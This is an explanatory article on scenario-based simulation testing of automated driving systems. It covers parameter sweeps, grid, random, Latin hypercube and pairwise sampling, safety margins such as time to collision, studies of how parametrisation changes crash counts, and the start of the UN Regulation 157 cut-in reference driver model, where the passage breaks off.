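# Scenario-based simulation testing of automated vehicles: sweeping parameter ranges and deciding which runs are informative

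## Scenarios, parameters and the cost of testing every combination

Scenario-based simulation testing examines a vehicle's automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. Engineers describe a traffic situation, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping into the road, and simulate it many times with different speeds, distances and behaviours. An ADS's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed for, including roads, speeds and weather.

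Road testing alone is not enough to assess an automated vehicle's safety, because serious crashes are so rare per kilometre that a developer has to drive enormous distances to get a meaningful crash count. In *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues (2020) cite an estimate that it would take 11 billion miles in the United States to show that an automated vehicle has fewer fatal accidents than human drivers by a set factor, and 6.6 billion kilometres for a motorway system in Germany. Scenario-based testing leaves out the long uneventful stretches and keeps the events, which in their experience typically last around ten seconds.

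### What one run contains

A run is one execution of one fully specified situation in a simulator. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) describes the loop in which the software under test operates. A perception system uses data from cameras, lidar and radar to estimate where the vehicle is relative to other objects. A planner turns that estimate into a short-term path, and a controller turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration. The simulator then moves the vehicle and computes what the sensors would register next, and the cycle repeats. Braking late therefore changes the situation the software has to handle a moment later.

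Many tests include only part of this chain. In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) connected a motion planner to a commercial vehicle dynamics simulator. This kind of test can expose a bad plan but not a camera system's failure to detect a pedestrian.

Around the software stand a road, with its lanes, obstacles and surface friction, and the other road users. These can move in three ways:

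- Replayed road users repeat a recorded trajectory.
- Scripted road users follow instructions, for example to start walking when the vehicle is 20 metres away. The car ahead in Awasthi and colleagues' tests simply followed a speed profile.
- Reactive road users run on a behaviour model that responds to what the ADS does.

Replay is realistic only while the ADS drives much as the recorded vehicle did. If it brakes where that vehicle did not, a replayed cyclist may ride into the back of it. Riedmaier and colleagues raise the same objection to running an ADS passively in a car that someone else is driving. Real people would have reacted to the ADS's different decision, so the simulated outcome has limited validity. Reactive models remove the mismatch, but the tester then has to show that the models behave like people.

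The last part of a test case is the pass criterion. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) defines a test case as a scenario together with pass/fail criteria, typically a threshold on some measured quantity. The choice of criterion can determine whether a study finds any failures. Awasthi and colleagues' planner treated its distance to the car ahead as a hard constraint, and no run ended in a collision. They also counted a run as a failure if the vehicle left the road or the planner found no solution, and all the failures they recorded were of these two kinds.

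### From a sentence to a set of numbers

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) introduced three levels of description that the field still uses. A functional scenario describes a situation in words that experts can discuss. For example, an automated vehicle drives past a row of parked vehicles while cyclists ride alongside it, and a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter and is ready to simulate. The table shows the pedestrian example at the logical and concrete levels, with made-up but plausible figures.

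| Parameter | Type | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle speed when the pedestrian appears | continuous | 20 to 60 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Distance from the vehicle to the pedestrian's path at that moment | continuous | 5 to 60 m | 18 m |
| Pedestrian's walking speed | continuous | 0.8 to 2.5 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Sideways gap to the nearest cyclist | continuous | 0.8 to 2.0 m | 1.1 m |
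| Number of cyclists | discrete | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 2 |
| What the pedestrian does in the lane | behavioural | walks on, hesitates or turns back | hesitates |

Continuous parameters can be tested at intermediate values. If the vehicle stops in time from 20 metres but hits the pedestrian from 18, the outcome changes somewhere between those distances, and a run at 19 narrows the range. Discrete parameters, such as the number of cyclists, can't always be refined this way, because there is no value between two and three. Behavioural parameters select or adjust the model that moves a road user. They can be switches, such as whether the road user hesitates, or numbers, such as how long the hesitation lasts. Some parameters exist only when others take certain values. For example, the sideways gap has no meaning when there are no cyclists.

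Even along a continuous range, inferring a result from neighbouring values assumes that a slight change in a parameter changes the result only slightly. Neurohr and colleagues point out that scenario-based testing often relies on this smoothness assumption. It can fail with machine-learned perception, which sometimes misclassifies an object after a minor change in the image. Passes at 18 and 20 metres therefore make a pass at 19 likely but not certain.

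A concrete scenario for testing sets the starting conditions and the rules, but not the outcome. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, part of an industry standard for describing scenarios, distinguishes specifying attributes, such as starting speeds, from specifying every road user's position at every moment. A tester needs the first kind of specification because the automated driving system has to choose its own path.

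Some combinations of values are also physically impossible. ASAM notes that a duration, a distance and a speed cannot all be chosen freely. Menzel and colleagues allowed for conditions between parameters, such as requiring an overtaking car to be faster than the car it overtakes. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) write in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* that practitioners did not adopt these conditions and that the standard format for logical scenarios left them out. Another approach is to write an abstract scenario, which specifies constraints, and use a solver to find situations that satisfy them. Putze, de Graaff and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* with an example similar to the pedestrian case, in which a cyclist crosses from behind three parked vehicles in front of a car travelling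 at 50 km/h.

### How quickly the combinations multiply

A parameter sweep is a set of runs that varies the parameters of a logical scenario across their ranges. The most obvious sweep tries every combination, which takes kⁿ runs for n parameters with k values each. With ten values each, five parameters need 100,000 runs and ten need 10 billion.

Neurohr and colleagues' 2025 paper reports that thousands of scenarios can be generated in seconds, but running them takes much longer. At ten seconds a run, one machine simulating in real time would need about twelve days for 100,000 runs and about 3,200 years for 10 billion. A thousand machines would still need a little over three years for the larger job, which would cover only one situation and one version of the software. Yes-or-no choices also multiply the number of scenarios. *ComOpT* (2021), which presents a testing tool for driving software,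 gives a worst case of 2ᴺ scenarios for N such choices, so twenty choices can produce more than a million.

Awasthi and colleagues ran full sweeps of a scenario in which their vehicle approached a slower car on a straight two-lane road. With eleven values each for the vehicle's speed, the other car's speed and the initial gap, they needed 1,331 runs, of which 108 failed. They then added the vehicle's sideways starting position, wind gusts and road friction. Eleven values for each of the six parameters would have required nearly 1.8 million runs, so they used a coarser grid, with five values for each speed and three for the starting position. This reduced the number of runs but left wider gaps between the tested values. Of the 19,800 combinations they simulated, 6,894 failed.

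### Grid, random, Latin hypercube and pairwise sampling

A sweep over every combination of evenly spaced parameter values is called a grid. Grids are easy to reproduce and plot, but Neurohr and colleagues point out that a fine grid produces many redundant tests, and any grid leaves gaps where a violation can go undetected. A grid also wastes runs by repeating the same few values of each parameter. With ten values per parameter, a grid of 100,000 runs tests only ten different speeds, each 10,000 times.

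Random sampling draws a new value for each parameter in every run, either uniformly across its range or from a distribution that reflects real traffic. A thousand runs then contain a thousand different speeds, and the tester can stop after any number of runs, however many parameters there are. However, the values can clump together and leave gaps. If ten values are drawn uniformly from a range divided into ten equal bands, each band has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of receiving none.

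Latin hypercube sampling prevents the runs from clumping along any single parameter. For ten runs, the tester divides every range into ten equal bands, uses each band exactly once, and pairs the speed bands with the distance bands at random. Awasthi and colleagues chose the starting runs for their search this way because they expected better coverage. However, the method does not guarantee coverage of combinations. Ten runs include only ten of the hundred possible pairs of speed and distance bands, so high speed with a short distance may be missing.

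Pairwise sampling uses a covering array, a list of runs in which every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other parameter. *A Tutorial on Sim-ATAV* (2019), a guide to a simulation tool for automated vehicles, gives an example with three parameters of at most four values each: 16 runs cover all pairs, while a full grid could need up to 64. For five parameters with ten values each, a covering array needs at least 100 runs, because any two parameters form 100 pairs of values. Practical arrays are somewhat larger, but still far smaller than the full grid of 100,000 runs. Finding the smallest possible array is computationally hard, as *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes, so tools generate arrays that are small but not necessarily the smallest.

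The evidence for pairwise testing comes from software in general. NIST (2016), the US standards institute, reports that one or two parameters cause most software failures and that no known failure involved more than six. This evidence applies only partly to driving. A serious pedestrian case may need high speed, a short distance and a pedestrian who stops in the lane, and a pairwise array can include every pair of these conditions without including all three in the same run. If each parameter has ten values, covering every combination of three parameters takes at least 1,000 runs. Tuncali and colleagues add that a fault may involve more parameters than the array covers in combination, so testers usually combine covering arrays with other techniques such as random testing.

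Covering arrays also require a list of values for each parameter, so testers must first divide continuous parameters such as speed and distance into steps. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid in which the array determines an interval for each parameter and random sampling determines the value inside it. Coarse methods do find faults. In tests of Baidu's Apollo driving software, *ComOpT*'s combinations of categories exposed collisions with crossing pedestrians and failures to make simple right turns.

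All four schemes spread runs across parameter values, but different values can produce similar events. For example, the vehicle stops with plenty of room at starting distances of 45, 50 and 55 metres. Putze and colleagues therefore judge the variety of a set of scenarios by the road users' trajectories instead of the inputs.

### Where the pedestrian case turns from easy to impossible

A little physics shows where the wasted runs lie. A vehicle at speed v whose system needs t seconds to react, and which then brakes at a constant deceleration a, stops after a distance of

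v·t + v²/2a

The distance a vehicle travels during its reaction time grows in proportion to speed, and its braking distance grows with the square of speed. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the vehicle needs 8.5 metres to stop from 30 km/h, 19 metres from 50 km/h and almost 26 metres from 60 km/h.

Now suppose the pedestrian stops in the lane. At 50 km/h, the vehicle can avoid a collision by braking alone if the pedestrian is more than 19 metres away, and can do so easily at 50 metres. Below 6.9 metres, it reaches the pedestrian before its brakes engage and hits at full speed regardless of what the software does. Between 6.9 and 19 metres, braking reduces the impact speed, to 29 km/h from 15 metres away and 14 km/h from 18 metres.

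A grid of ten speeds and ten distances over the ranges in the table has 100 points. According to the formula, the vehicle stops in time at 81 of them and cannot stop in time at the other 19. Only about twenty points lie next to the line between the two groups, and the formula predicts the results for the rest without a simulation. Riedmaier and colleagues similarly note that a cut-in run adds nothing relevant to a safety assessment when the other car is far ahead and pulling away.

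The other parameters matter most near the line. A pedestrian who walks on briskly may have left the lane by the time a braking vehicle arrives, while one who hesitates is still in it. The vehicle can steer around the pedestrian if the space beside it is empty, but not if two cyclists are there. From 50 metres, none of this should change the outcome.

That line describes an idealised vehicle, however, and the real performance boundary (the border in parameter space between runs the system passes and runs it fails) can differ. If the ADS recognises the pedestrian a second late, its boundary at 50 km/h moves out by 14 metres. A failure at 50 metres would be the most valuable result in the sweep, because it would have been physically avoidable. That is a reason to keep some runs, though not most, in the easy region.

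Tuncali and colleagues search for what they call glancing cases, which are collisions at very low speed, because these show designers how the vehicle behaves at the boundary between meeting a requirement and violating it. They also want to find collisions that the vehicle could have avoided. Deciding whether a collision was avoidable requires assuming a driver's reaction time and braking strength. A UN regulation takes both from a reference driver model, a simulated human whose performance sets the standard.

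### Measuring how close a run came

A pass or fail result discards most of this information, which can be kept by giving each run a safety margin, a number for how close it came to failure. The simplest margin is the smallest distance to any other road user. The most widely used is time to collision (TTC), the gap to the other road user divided by the closing speed. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces TTC to work by Hayward in 1972. A car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, towards a pedestrian standing 19 metres ahead has a TTC of 1.4 seconds.

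Another margin is the deceleration needed to avoid the crash:

required deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

This form assumes that the other road user keeps a constant speed or stands still. For the same pedestrian it gives 5.1 m/s². If the vehicle has not braked half a second later, the gap is down to 12 metres and the required deceleration is 8 m/s², the most the example vehicle can achieve. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) reviews a measure that divides the required deceleration by the available one; at a value of 1 or more, braking can no longer prevent the collision. For a required 5.1 m/s², the value is about two thirds on dry asphalt and more than 2 on ice.

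TTC and required deceleration can rank the same runs differently. Required deceleration equals closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so a TTC of 1.5 seconds requires gentle braking of 1.9 m/s² at 20 km/h but 5.6 m/s² at 60 km/h. Selecting runs for low TTC will therefore include some slow, harmless encounters.

TTC has a larger weakness at crossings. It usually treats both road users as moving points, and it is infinite unless the points would reach the same place at the same instant. Westhofen and colleagues warn that this makes it unreliable at junctions. A pedestrian walking toward the vehicle's lane can have an infinite TTC until they step in front of the vehicle. One remedy is to give the road users width and length. Another is to measure the time between one road user leaving the area where their paths cross and the other entering it. The tester must also reduce each run to one number,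 commonly the value at the worst moment, and the review finds no universal rule for doing so.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose n runs produce no failure at all. If the true chance of failure in a run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1−p)ⁿ. The values of p that remain credible at 95% confidence are those for which this chance is at least 5%. Setting (1−p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for small p gives

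p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A thousand runs without a failure therefore put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes three million runs without a failure.

This rule requires random, independent draws, which excludes regular grids and scenarios that engineers picked by hand. The bound also holds only for the distribution that supplied the draws. In the pedestrian example, about one in six uniform draws across the ranges in the table produces a situation that the braking formula makes impossible. Stretching the distance range from 60 to 115 metres halves that share, with no change to the vehicle. Neurohr and colleagues explicitly define a failure probability that depends on the pass criterion, the logical scenario, the simulator and the sampling method. The results apply to real roads only if the draws follow the frequencies of real traffic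 and the simulator is accurate.

### Four purposes, four kinds of informative run

A run is informative if its result could change an estimate, a decision or the list of known faults. Which runs are informative depends on why the engineers are testing.

When testers want to find failures, discovering one new kind is more useful than a thousand passes, but seeing it for the tenth time adds little. In their three-parameter case, Awasthi and colleagues chose each new run using a surrogate model, a statistical approximation of the simulator that takes less computation to run. In its better configurations, the search needed fewer than 100 runs on average to find an example of each of the two kinds of failure that the 1,331-run grid had revealed. Testers can learn almost nothing from those few runs about how common either kind is.

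Passing runs are as useful as failing ones for mapping the performance boundary, provided they lie close to it. Neurohr and colleagues caution that an optimiser may miss a separate unsafe region, and suggest repeating the search from different starting points.

Estimating a crash rate requires runs whose probability of occurring on the road is known, including uneventful passes. A collection of hand-picked crashes is nearly useless for this because nobody can tell how often each would occur. Riedmaier and colleagues therefore consider selecting extreme cases efficient for finding counterexamples but poorly suited to statistical claims. Importance sampling can focus on dangerous cases and still estimate a crash rate, because it draws those cases more often than they occur on the road and weights the results to correct for it.

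A fixed set of scenarios is most useful for comparing two software releases. Engineers simulate the same concrete scenarios, with the same random seeds, on the old and new versions and look for results that differ. Scenarios that both versions pass comfortably, or that neither could pass, reveal no difference, so past failures and near misses are the best ones to include. However, Riedmaier and colleagues oppose small sets of standard scenarios in regulations because developers would optimise for them, and the score would then no longer reflect how the vehicle drives elsewhere. A company that tunes each release against the same few thousand runs faces the same problem.

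## How the choice of parameters changes what a sweep finds

Grids, random draws and covering arrays all start from a finished list of parameters. Two engineers describing the same traffic situation may list different ones, such as where another car starts or when it meets the tested vehicle. Glasmacher, Sonntag and Eckstein (2025), in *Comparison of Parametrization Approaches for Scenario-Based Testing*, call this choice the parametrisation and separate it from the later step of giving each parameter a value or a range. The parametrisation can change the number of collisions in a sweep even when the traffic situation and the tested software stay the same.

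### Fixing the start or fixing the meeting

In one example scenario, the tested vehicle drives straight through a crossroads and another car comes from the right, also going straight. Trying every combination of 5, 10, 15 and 20 m/s for the two cars makes a grid of 16 runs.

A sweep might test two cars on crossing paths, each at 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres per second, which gives 16 runs. If both cars start 40 metres from the crossing point, they take 8, 4, 2.7 or 2 seconds to reach it, depending on their speed. They arrive together only in the four runs where their speeds are equal. In the other 12, the faster car leaves the junction before the slower one gets there. If the engineers instead set both cars to reach the crossing point after 4 seconds, the simulator starts each car 20, 40, 60 or 80 metres away, depending on its speed, and the cars meet in all 16 runs. A vehicle that never brakes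 would crash in 25% of the runs in the first design and 100% in the second.

The second design assumes that the tested vehicle will hold its speed. Suppose both cars approach at 10 m/s from 40 metres, and the tested vehicle brakes gently, at 2 m/s², down to 5 m/s, as a careful driver might before any junction. It arrives after 6.75 seconds, but the other car arrived at 4 seconds and was gone less than a second later. The simulator records no collision and a gap of about two seconds, so the run counts as a pass even though the intended conflict never occurred. A vehicle that could not detect crossing traffic would have got the same result, provided it slowed for every junction.

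One way to keep the encounter is to let the other car adjust its speed. ASAM's *7.4 Actions*, part of the same industry standard for describing scenarios, includes a command that controls a road user's speed so that it reaches one point when the tested vehicle reaches another. In the example, the other car would also slow down and arrive after 6.75 seconds.

Testers can also leave the other car alone and check afterwards whether the encounter took place. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* mentions that a scenario can include validity criteria, which may affect the test result. A criterion for the crossroads might require the two cars to arrive within a second of each other. Discarding every run that fails this criterion would be a mistake, though, because slowing down early is sometimes good driving that prevents a conflict.

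Fixed test collections can also lose the encounters they were built to test. *Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea* (Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller, 2020) uses a counterexample to show that a test's quality depends on the system it tests, so faults can stay hidden when engineers reuse old scenarios on a new system. A company that compares releases on the same concrete scenarios therefore has to check whether a new release passed because it handled the conflict better or because its timing changed and the conflict never occurred.

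### One junction, three parametrisations

Glasmacher and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University measured how much this matters. They simulated the crossroads situation on a model of a real German junction, using a platform built on the open-source driving simulator CARLA. The other car always followed the same path, and only the method for setting its speed differed.

| | Constant speed | Synchronised | Adaptive |
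|---|---|---|---|
| What the other car does | keeps its initial speed | aims for a collision up to a set point, then keeps its speed | aims for a collision all the way |
| When it stops adjusting | never adjusts | 0 to 2 s before the conflict | does not stop |
| Its maximum acceleration or braking | none | 9.81 m/s² | 1 to 9.81 m/s² |
| Concrete scenarios | 6,804 | 20,412 | 27,216 |

All three versions shared four other parameters. The first two were the cars' initial speeds, which each ranged from 3 to 20 m/s. The third was the predicted time before the crash, which ranged from 0.3 to 5 seconds, and the simulator used it to calculate the starting positions. The fourth, the predicted priority level, describes which car is due to arrive first and by how much. If neither car changes speed, values between −1 and 1 lead to a collision, and values of −1.5 and 1.5 lead to a near miss. The target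 value is 0 in the two versions with an adjusting car. Sampling was uniform, and each of these two versions needed several times as many scenarios because it had an extra parameter.

The tested vehicle had one of four behaviours:

- It did not react to the other car at all.
- It had an emergency brake, which applied 9.81 m/s² when the TTC fell below one second or the other car came too close.
- It had a junction assistant, which predicted the gap between the two cars' passages and gently accelerated or braked, at 2 m/s², if that gap was under a second.
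- It had both, with the emergency brake overriding the assistant.

Each behaviour had two variants, one that kept its approach speed and one that slowed to 3 m/s for the junction, which gave eight systems and 435,456 runs.

When the other car kept a constant speed and the tested vehicle did not react, every scenario with a priority level strictly between −1 and 1 ended in a crash, as planned. Synchronising the other car generally produced more crashes when the tested vehicle had no emergency brake, and fewer when it had one. Glasmacher and colleagues attribute the drop to the other car adjusting its speed towards a priority level of 0, which moved some encounters into a position where the emergency brake could more easily prevent a crash. In some runs, the other car stopped adjusting so early that its change of speed removed the conflict.

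When the other vehicle reacted, the adaptive car caused more crashes than the synchronised one, because the other vehicle could avoid a crash only by stopping before the conflict area, unless the starting conditions kept the two from meeting. When the other vehicle did not react, the synchronised car caused more crashes, because it could always use the full 9.81 m/s² of acceleration, while the adaptive car often had less. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of reacting for longer. Few cars on the road can accelerate at 9.81 m/s², which would take a car from 0 to 100 km/h in 2.8 seconds.

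The choice of parameters also changed the other car's speed at impact. This speed was highest in the constant-speed version, which did not produce the most crashes, so a parametrisation that produces more crashes can produce milder ones. Impact speeds in the synchronised and adaptive versions were similar when the tested vehicle had the junction assistant, but clearly different when it had the emergency brake.

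The lead time before the predicted crash also mattered. When it was close to zero, no system could do much, and the three versions gave similar results. With more time, the tested vehicle could react, but the two cars also had more time to deviate from the planned encounter. In scenarios that began as near misses, the adaptive car needed some time to create a conflict, so crashes first became more common and then rarer as the lead time grew.

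Glasmacher and colleagues advise testers to allow enough time for a reaction but to keep the scenario no longer than the effect they want to see. They also warn against comparing results from two scenarios without knowing how each was built, and recommend documenting the main design decisions. They suggest choosing a parametrisation based on the purpose of the test. If the tested vehicle has no chance to react, a predefined movement for the other car is enough. If the aim is to make the tested vehicle fail, the other car should keep trying to cause a collision until the end. If the aim is realistic behaviour, the tester needs a model of how people drive instead of either of these approaches.

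They expect similar effects in other situations, since nothing in their models depends on the type of road user. It is plausible that the effects would go in the same direction, but not that they would be the same size, because the study covers only one junction and a few simple rules, and it samples parameter values uniformly, which does not reflect real traffic.

### Crashes caused by traffic that cannot react

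When the tested vehicle departs from the plan, it can also run into unintended conflicts. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave the tested vehicle a new trajectory in 2,636 recorded traffic scenes, such as a different turn, a shifted lane position or a slower approach. When the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements, at least one road user collided with the tested vehicle in 83.46% of the scenes. This rate is not typical of replay, because the selection favoured trajectories that would force other road users to respond.

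With recorded traffic, an average of 0.98 road users per scene collided with the tested vehicle through their own fault. Replacing the recordings with six learned traffic models cut this to between 0.14 and 0.62, depending on the model. The models still did much worse than standard realism tests suggest. In those tests, one model controls every vehicle, including the tested one, and can coordinate them all. The three models with the fewest collisions in those tests had about 0.01 per scene, but about 0.14 when the tested vehicle drove independently.

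*Apollo World* (2026) reports that making simulated traffic reactive removed 86.54% of the collisions seen with replayed traffic in ordinary scenes and 93.68% in safety-critical ones. Some of those collisions may have been real faults of the tested vehicle, since a cautious driver can make up for someone else's mistake. How cautiously the traffic drives is therefore also a parameter. In a set of dense scenes, the tested vehicle collided in 2.1% of runs with the most cautious traffic setting, 3.8% with the default and 15.6% with the most aggressive.

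### What a simplified manoeuvre leaves out

Parameters also reduce a continuous movement to a few numbers. A tester might describe a cut-in by the other car's initial speed and how fast it moves sideways, and assume both stay constant. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, checked whether such simplifications change the assessment of a driving system. They used drone recordings from German motorways of 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs (in which the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one) and 482 cases of hard braking by the car ahead. They simulated each recorded manoeuvre with ten different starting gaps and four simulated drivers, then repeated the runs with simplified versions of the manoeuvres.

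In cut-ins, treating the lane change as instantaneous usually created false failures, because the simulated driver had less time to react than in the recorded manoeuvre. In cut-outs, combining an instantaneous lane change with constant speeds hid nearly all the failures of two of the four simulated drivers. In the braking cases, replacing the recorded speed curve with a steady or smoothly shaped slowdown also hid many failures. The results also depended on the pass criterion, so a scenario description that works for counting collisions may not work for judging time to collision (TTC).

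Adding the other car's average acceleration improved the cut-in results. Mathematically compressing the recorded curves into four or five numbers generally gave even better results. But each extra parameter makes it harder to estimate how often a combination of values occurs in traffic, so de Gelder and Op den Camp accept that a simpler description is sometimes preferable. They want regulators to require a justification of the chosen parameters, and they recommend also simulating some manoeuvres exactly as recorded to check the simplification. Sensitivity analysis can also help with choosing parameters, because it measures how strongly each one affects the danger in a scenario. *Taming Uncertainty in Critical Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) found in a motorway case that it can help some search methods find critical cases.

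### Pedestrians who decide when to cross

A pedestrian's behaviour is harder to put into numbers than a lane change, because the pedestrian watches the approaching vehicle and decides what to do. In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) studied how much the pedestrian model affects a test. They used COMMOTIONS, a model that simulates imperfect perception, decision-making and movement. Different settings represent different people, and chance makes the same simulated person act differently from one run to the next.

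The test used one pedestrian and one vehicle at a zebra crossing without traffic lights, with the vehicle approaching at 30 km/h. The pedestrian started two metres from the kerb when the vehicle was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds away. The researchers compared COMMOTIONS with the standard pedestrian in CARLA, which walks to a destination with simple avoidance and has no model of the decision to cross. They paired each pedestrian model with two vehicle controllers, CARLA's own and the open-source driving software Autoware, and ran each combination 20 times at each timing. For COMMOTIONS, the 20 runs consisted of four runs for each of five simulated people.

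The standard pedestrian had several collisions, mostly when the vehicle started 10 or 14 seconds away, while COMMOTIONS pedestrians had none. About 10% of COMMOTIONS pedestrians crossed first when the vehicle started 6 seconds away, and nearly all did at 18 seconds. The standard pedestrian's choices followed no clear trend. With CARLA's controller and a 6-second gap, the vehicle braked harder than 2.5 m/s² in more than 80% of runs with the standard pedestrian, but in fewer than 20% with COMMOTIONS pedestrians.

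An engineer using the standard pedestrian model could therefore spend weeks on crashes that happen because it cannot judge a gap in traffic. The comparison is flawed, though, because CARLA could place its pedestrian only at the nearest available point on its navigation map, so the two models did not always start from the same spot.

Wang and colleagues then looked for dangerous but believable encounters. For each of 100 simulated pedestrians, they searched starting times between 6 and 18 seconds for the lowest post-encroachment time (PET), the time between the pedestrian and the vehicle passing the point where their paths cross. Only eight pedestrians had a PET below 1.5 seconds, and repeated runs of those eight at the same timing did not always produce one that low.

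The researchers used these encounters to tune the distance at which CARLA's controller starts an emergency stop. They also tuned it separately on randomly timed COMMOTIONS encounters and on an older jaywalker model, whose pedestrians can dash into the road, freeze or turn back. Each set had the same number of scenarios. They looked for the distance that caused the least delay while keeping PET at 1.5 seconds or more and braking at 2.5 m/s² or less. The table shows how each version performed on the 100 combinations of person and timing from the search.

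| Controller | Mean PET | Lowest PET | Runs with hard braking | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Tuned on dangerous COMMOTIONS encounters | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Tuned on random COMMOTIONS encounters | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Tuned on the jaywalker model | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning the vehicle on the jaywalker scenario made it safe but overcautious, with twice the original delay. Tuning on random encounters gave the smoothest driving but left at least one case below the safety limit. Tuning on the dangerous COMMOTIONS encounters eliminated such cases with almost no loss of comfort or time.

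That result is promising, but the test favoured the winning version. The 100 timings were the worst ones for the original controller, and some were also used to tune the winning version. Changing the braking distance changes when the vehicle reaches the crossing, so a tuned controller's worst timing may be a different one. Repeating the search against each tuned controller would show whether tuning removed the dangerous timings or only shifted them. The controller was also a basic one that does not actively yield, and the study changed only one setting, with no other traffic present. COMMOTIONS reproduced the outcomes of encounters between people in a driving and walking simulator, but it leaves out groups, eye contact and local customs. Tests of complete driving systems also face the problem of whether a crash found by search could happen on a real road.

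### Choosing values inside the ranges

After choosing the parameters, the tester has to choose their values. A common shortcut is to have an expert pick them, for example by dividing speed into low, medium and high and testing one value for each. Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues argue in *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling* (2023) that a speed representative of a straight road may not be representative of a sharp bend. They instead propose semi-concrete scenarios, which fix discrete choices such as the type of vehicle but leave continuous parameters as ranges, from which values are then drawn at random.

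One study tested an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. The researchers made 50 versions of it with deliberately inserted faults and scored each test suite by how many faulty versions it detected. They compared fixed values chosen by experts with random draws from each parameter's full range and from one of three narrower bands. The smallest suites included every option at least once, and the larger ones included every pair of options. The researchers repeated the random draws ten times.

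| Method | Scenarios covering every option | Scenarios covering every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' fixed values | 7 | 80 |
| Random values from the full range | 5 | 30 |
| Random values from narrower bands | 7 | 80 |

Among the small suites, five scenarios with values chosen at random from the full range detected more faults than the experts' seven (p = 0.042, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 4% of the time if the methods were equally good). The narrower bands also did better than the experts' values, but less clearly (p = 0.069). Among the larger suites, 30 full-range scenarios did about as well as the experts' 80, and 80 scenarios from the narrower bands did clearly better (p < 0.005). Suites with more scenarios generally detected more faults.

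Birkemeyer and colleagues also added a check against empty runs. If no object came into the sensor's view within the first ten seconds, the program drew new values, up to 50 times. This improved the five-scenario suite (p = 0.03) but made little difference to the larger ones. It increased simulation effort by a median of 1.2% for full ranges and 14% for narrower bands. A run that passes the check gives the cruise control something to respond to, but may still not lead to a dangerous encounter.

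Birkemeyer and Schaefer's later comparison, *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, suggests the advantage is smaller for large suites. They used 62 faulty versions of a cruise control and a space of 152 trillion possible scenarios. Random parameter values again improved suites of seven scenarios, but with 80 scenarios the median scores were similar to those of pairwise coverage with expert-chosen values. Choosing whole scenarios at random also gave similar medians, but the suites varied more, so a team that generates only one is more likely to get a poor one. Both studies concern a driver-assistance function that controls only speed, and artificial faults may be easier or harder to find than developers' real mistakes.

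## The UN cut-in test: separating avoidable from unavoidable collisions

Values drawn at random from wide ranges will include cut-ins where no driver could avoid a crash. A developer looking for faults can discard those runs, but an authority that approves cars needs a rule for which crashes count against the system. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) provides one for automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's speed and steering within its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. An active system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

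The regulation's guidance uses a reference driver model to decide which collisions are preventable. If this simulated "competent and careful" driver avoids the collision, the ADS has to avoid it too. Waymo has its own reference models, called NIEON and ReD.

The guidance covers three situations: a car cutting in, a car leaving the lane and revealing a slower one, and a car ahead braking suddenly. The main parameters of the cut-in are the speeds of the two cars, the forward and sideways gaps between them, and the sideways speed of the car cutting in. Testers can add others, such as road friction, curvature or lighting. The guidance also includes charts of simulated parameter combinations for speeds up to 60 km/h, the regulation's original limit.

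The values below come from the version in force since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) records a later supplement on lane changes and terminology. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed rewording the clause on preventable collisions while keeping its principle, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026).

### Two cut-ins, step by step

The regulation describes two driver models. The first can only brake, and it works through a fixed sequence:

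- It ignores the other car until that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, since cars normally wander that much.
- It takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, and sees a danger only if the time to collision (TTC) is below 2 seconds.
- It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
- Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². Once the other car is fully in front, the limit is 0.85 g.

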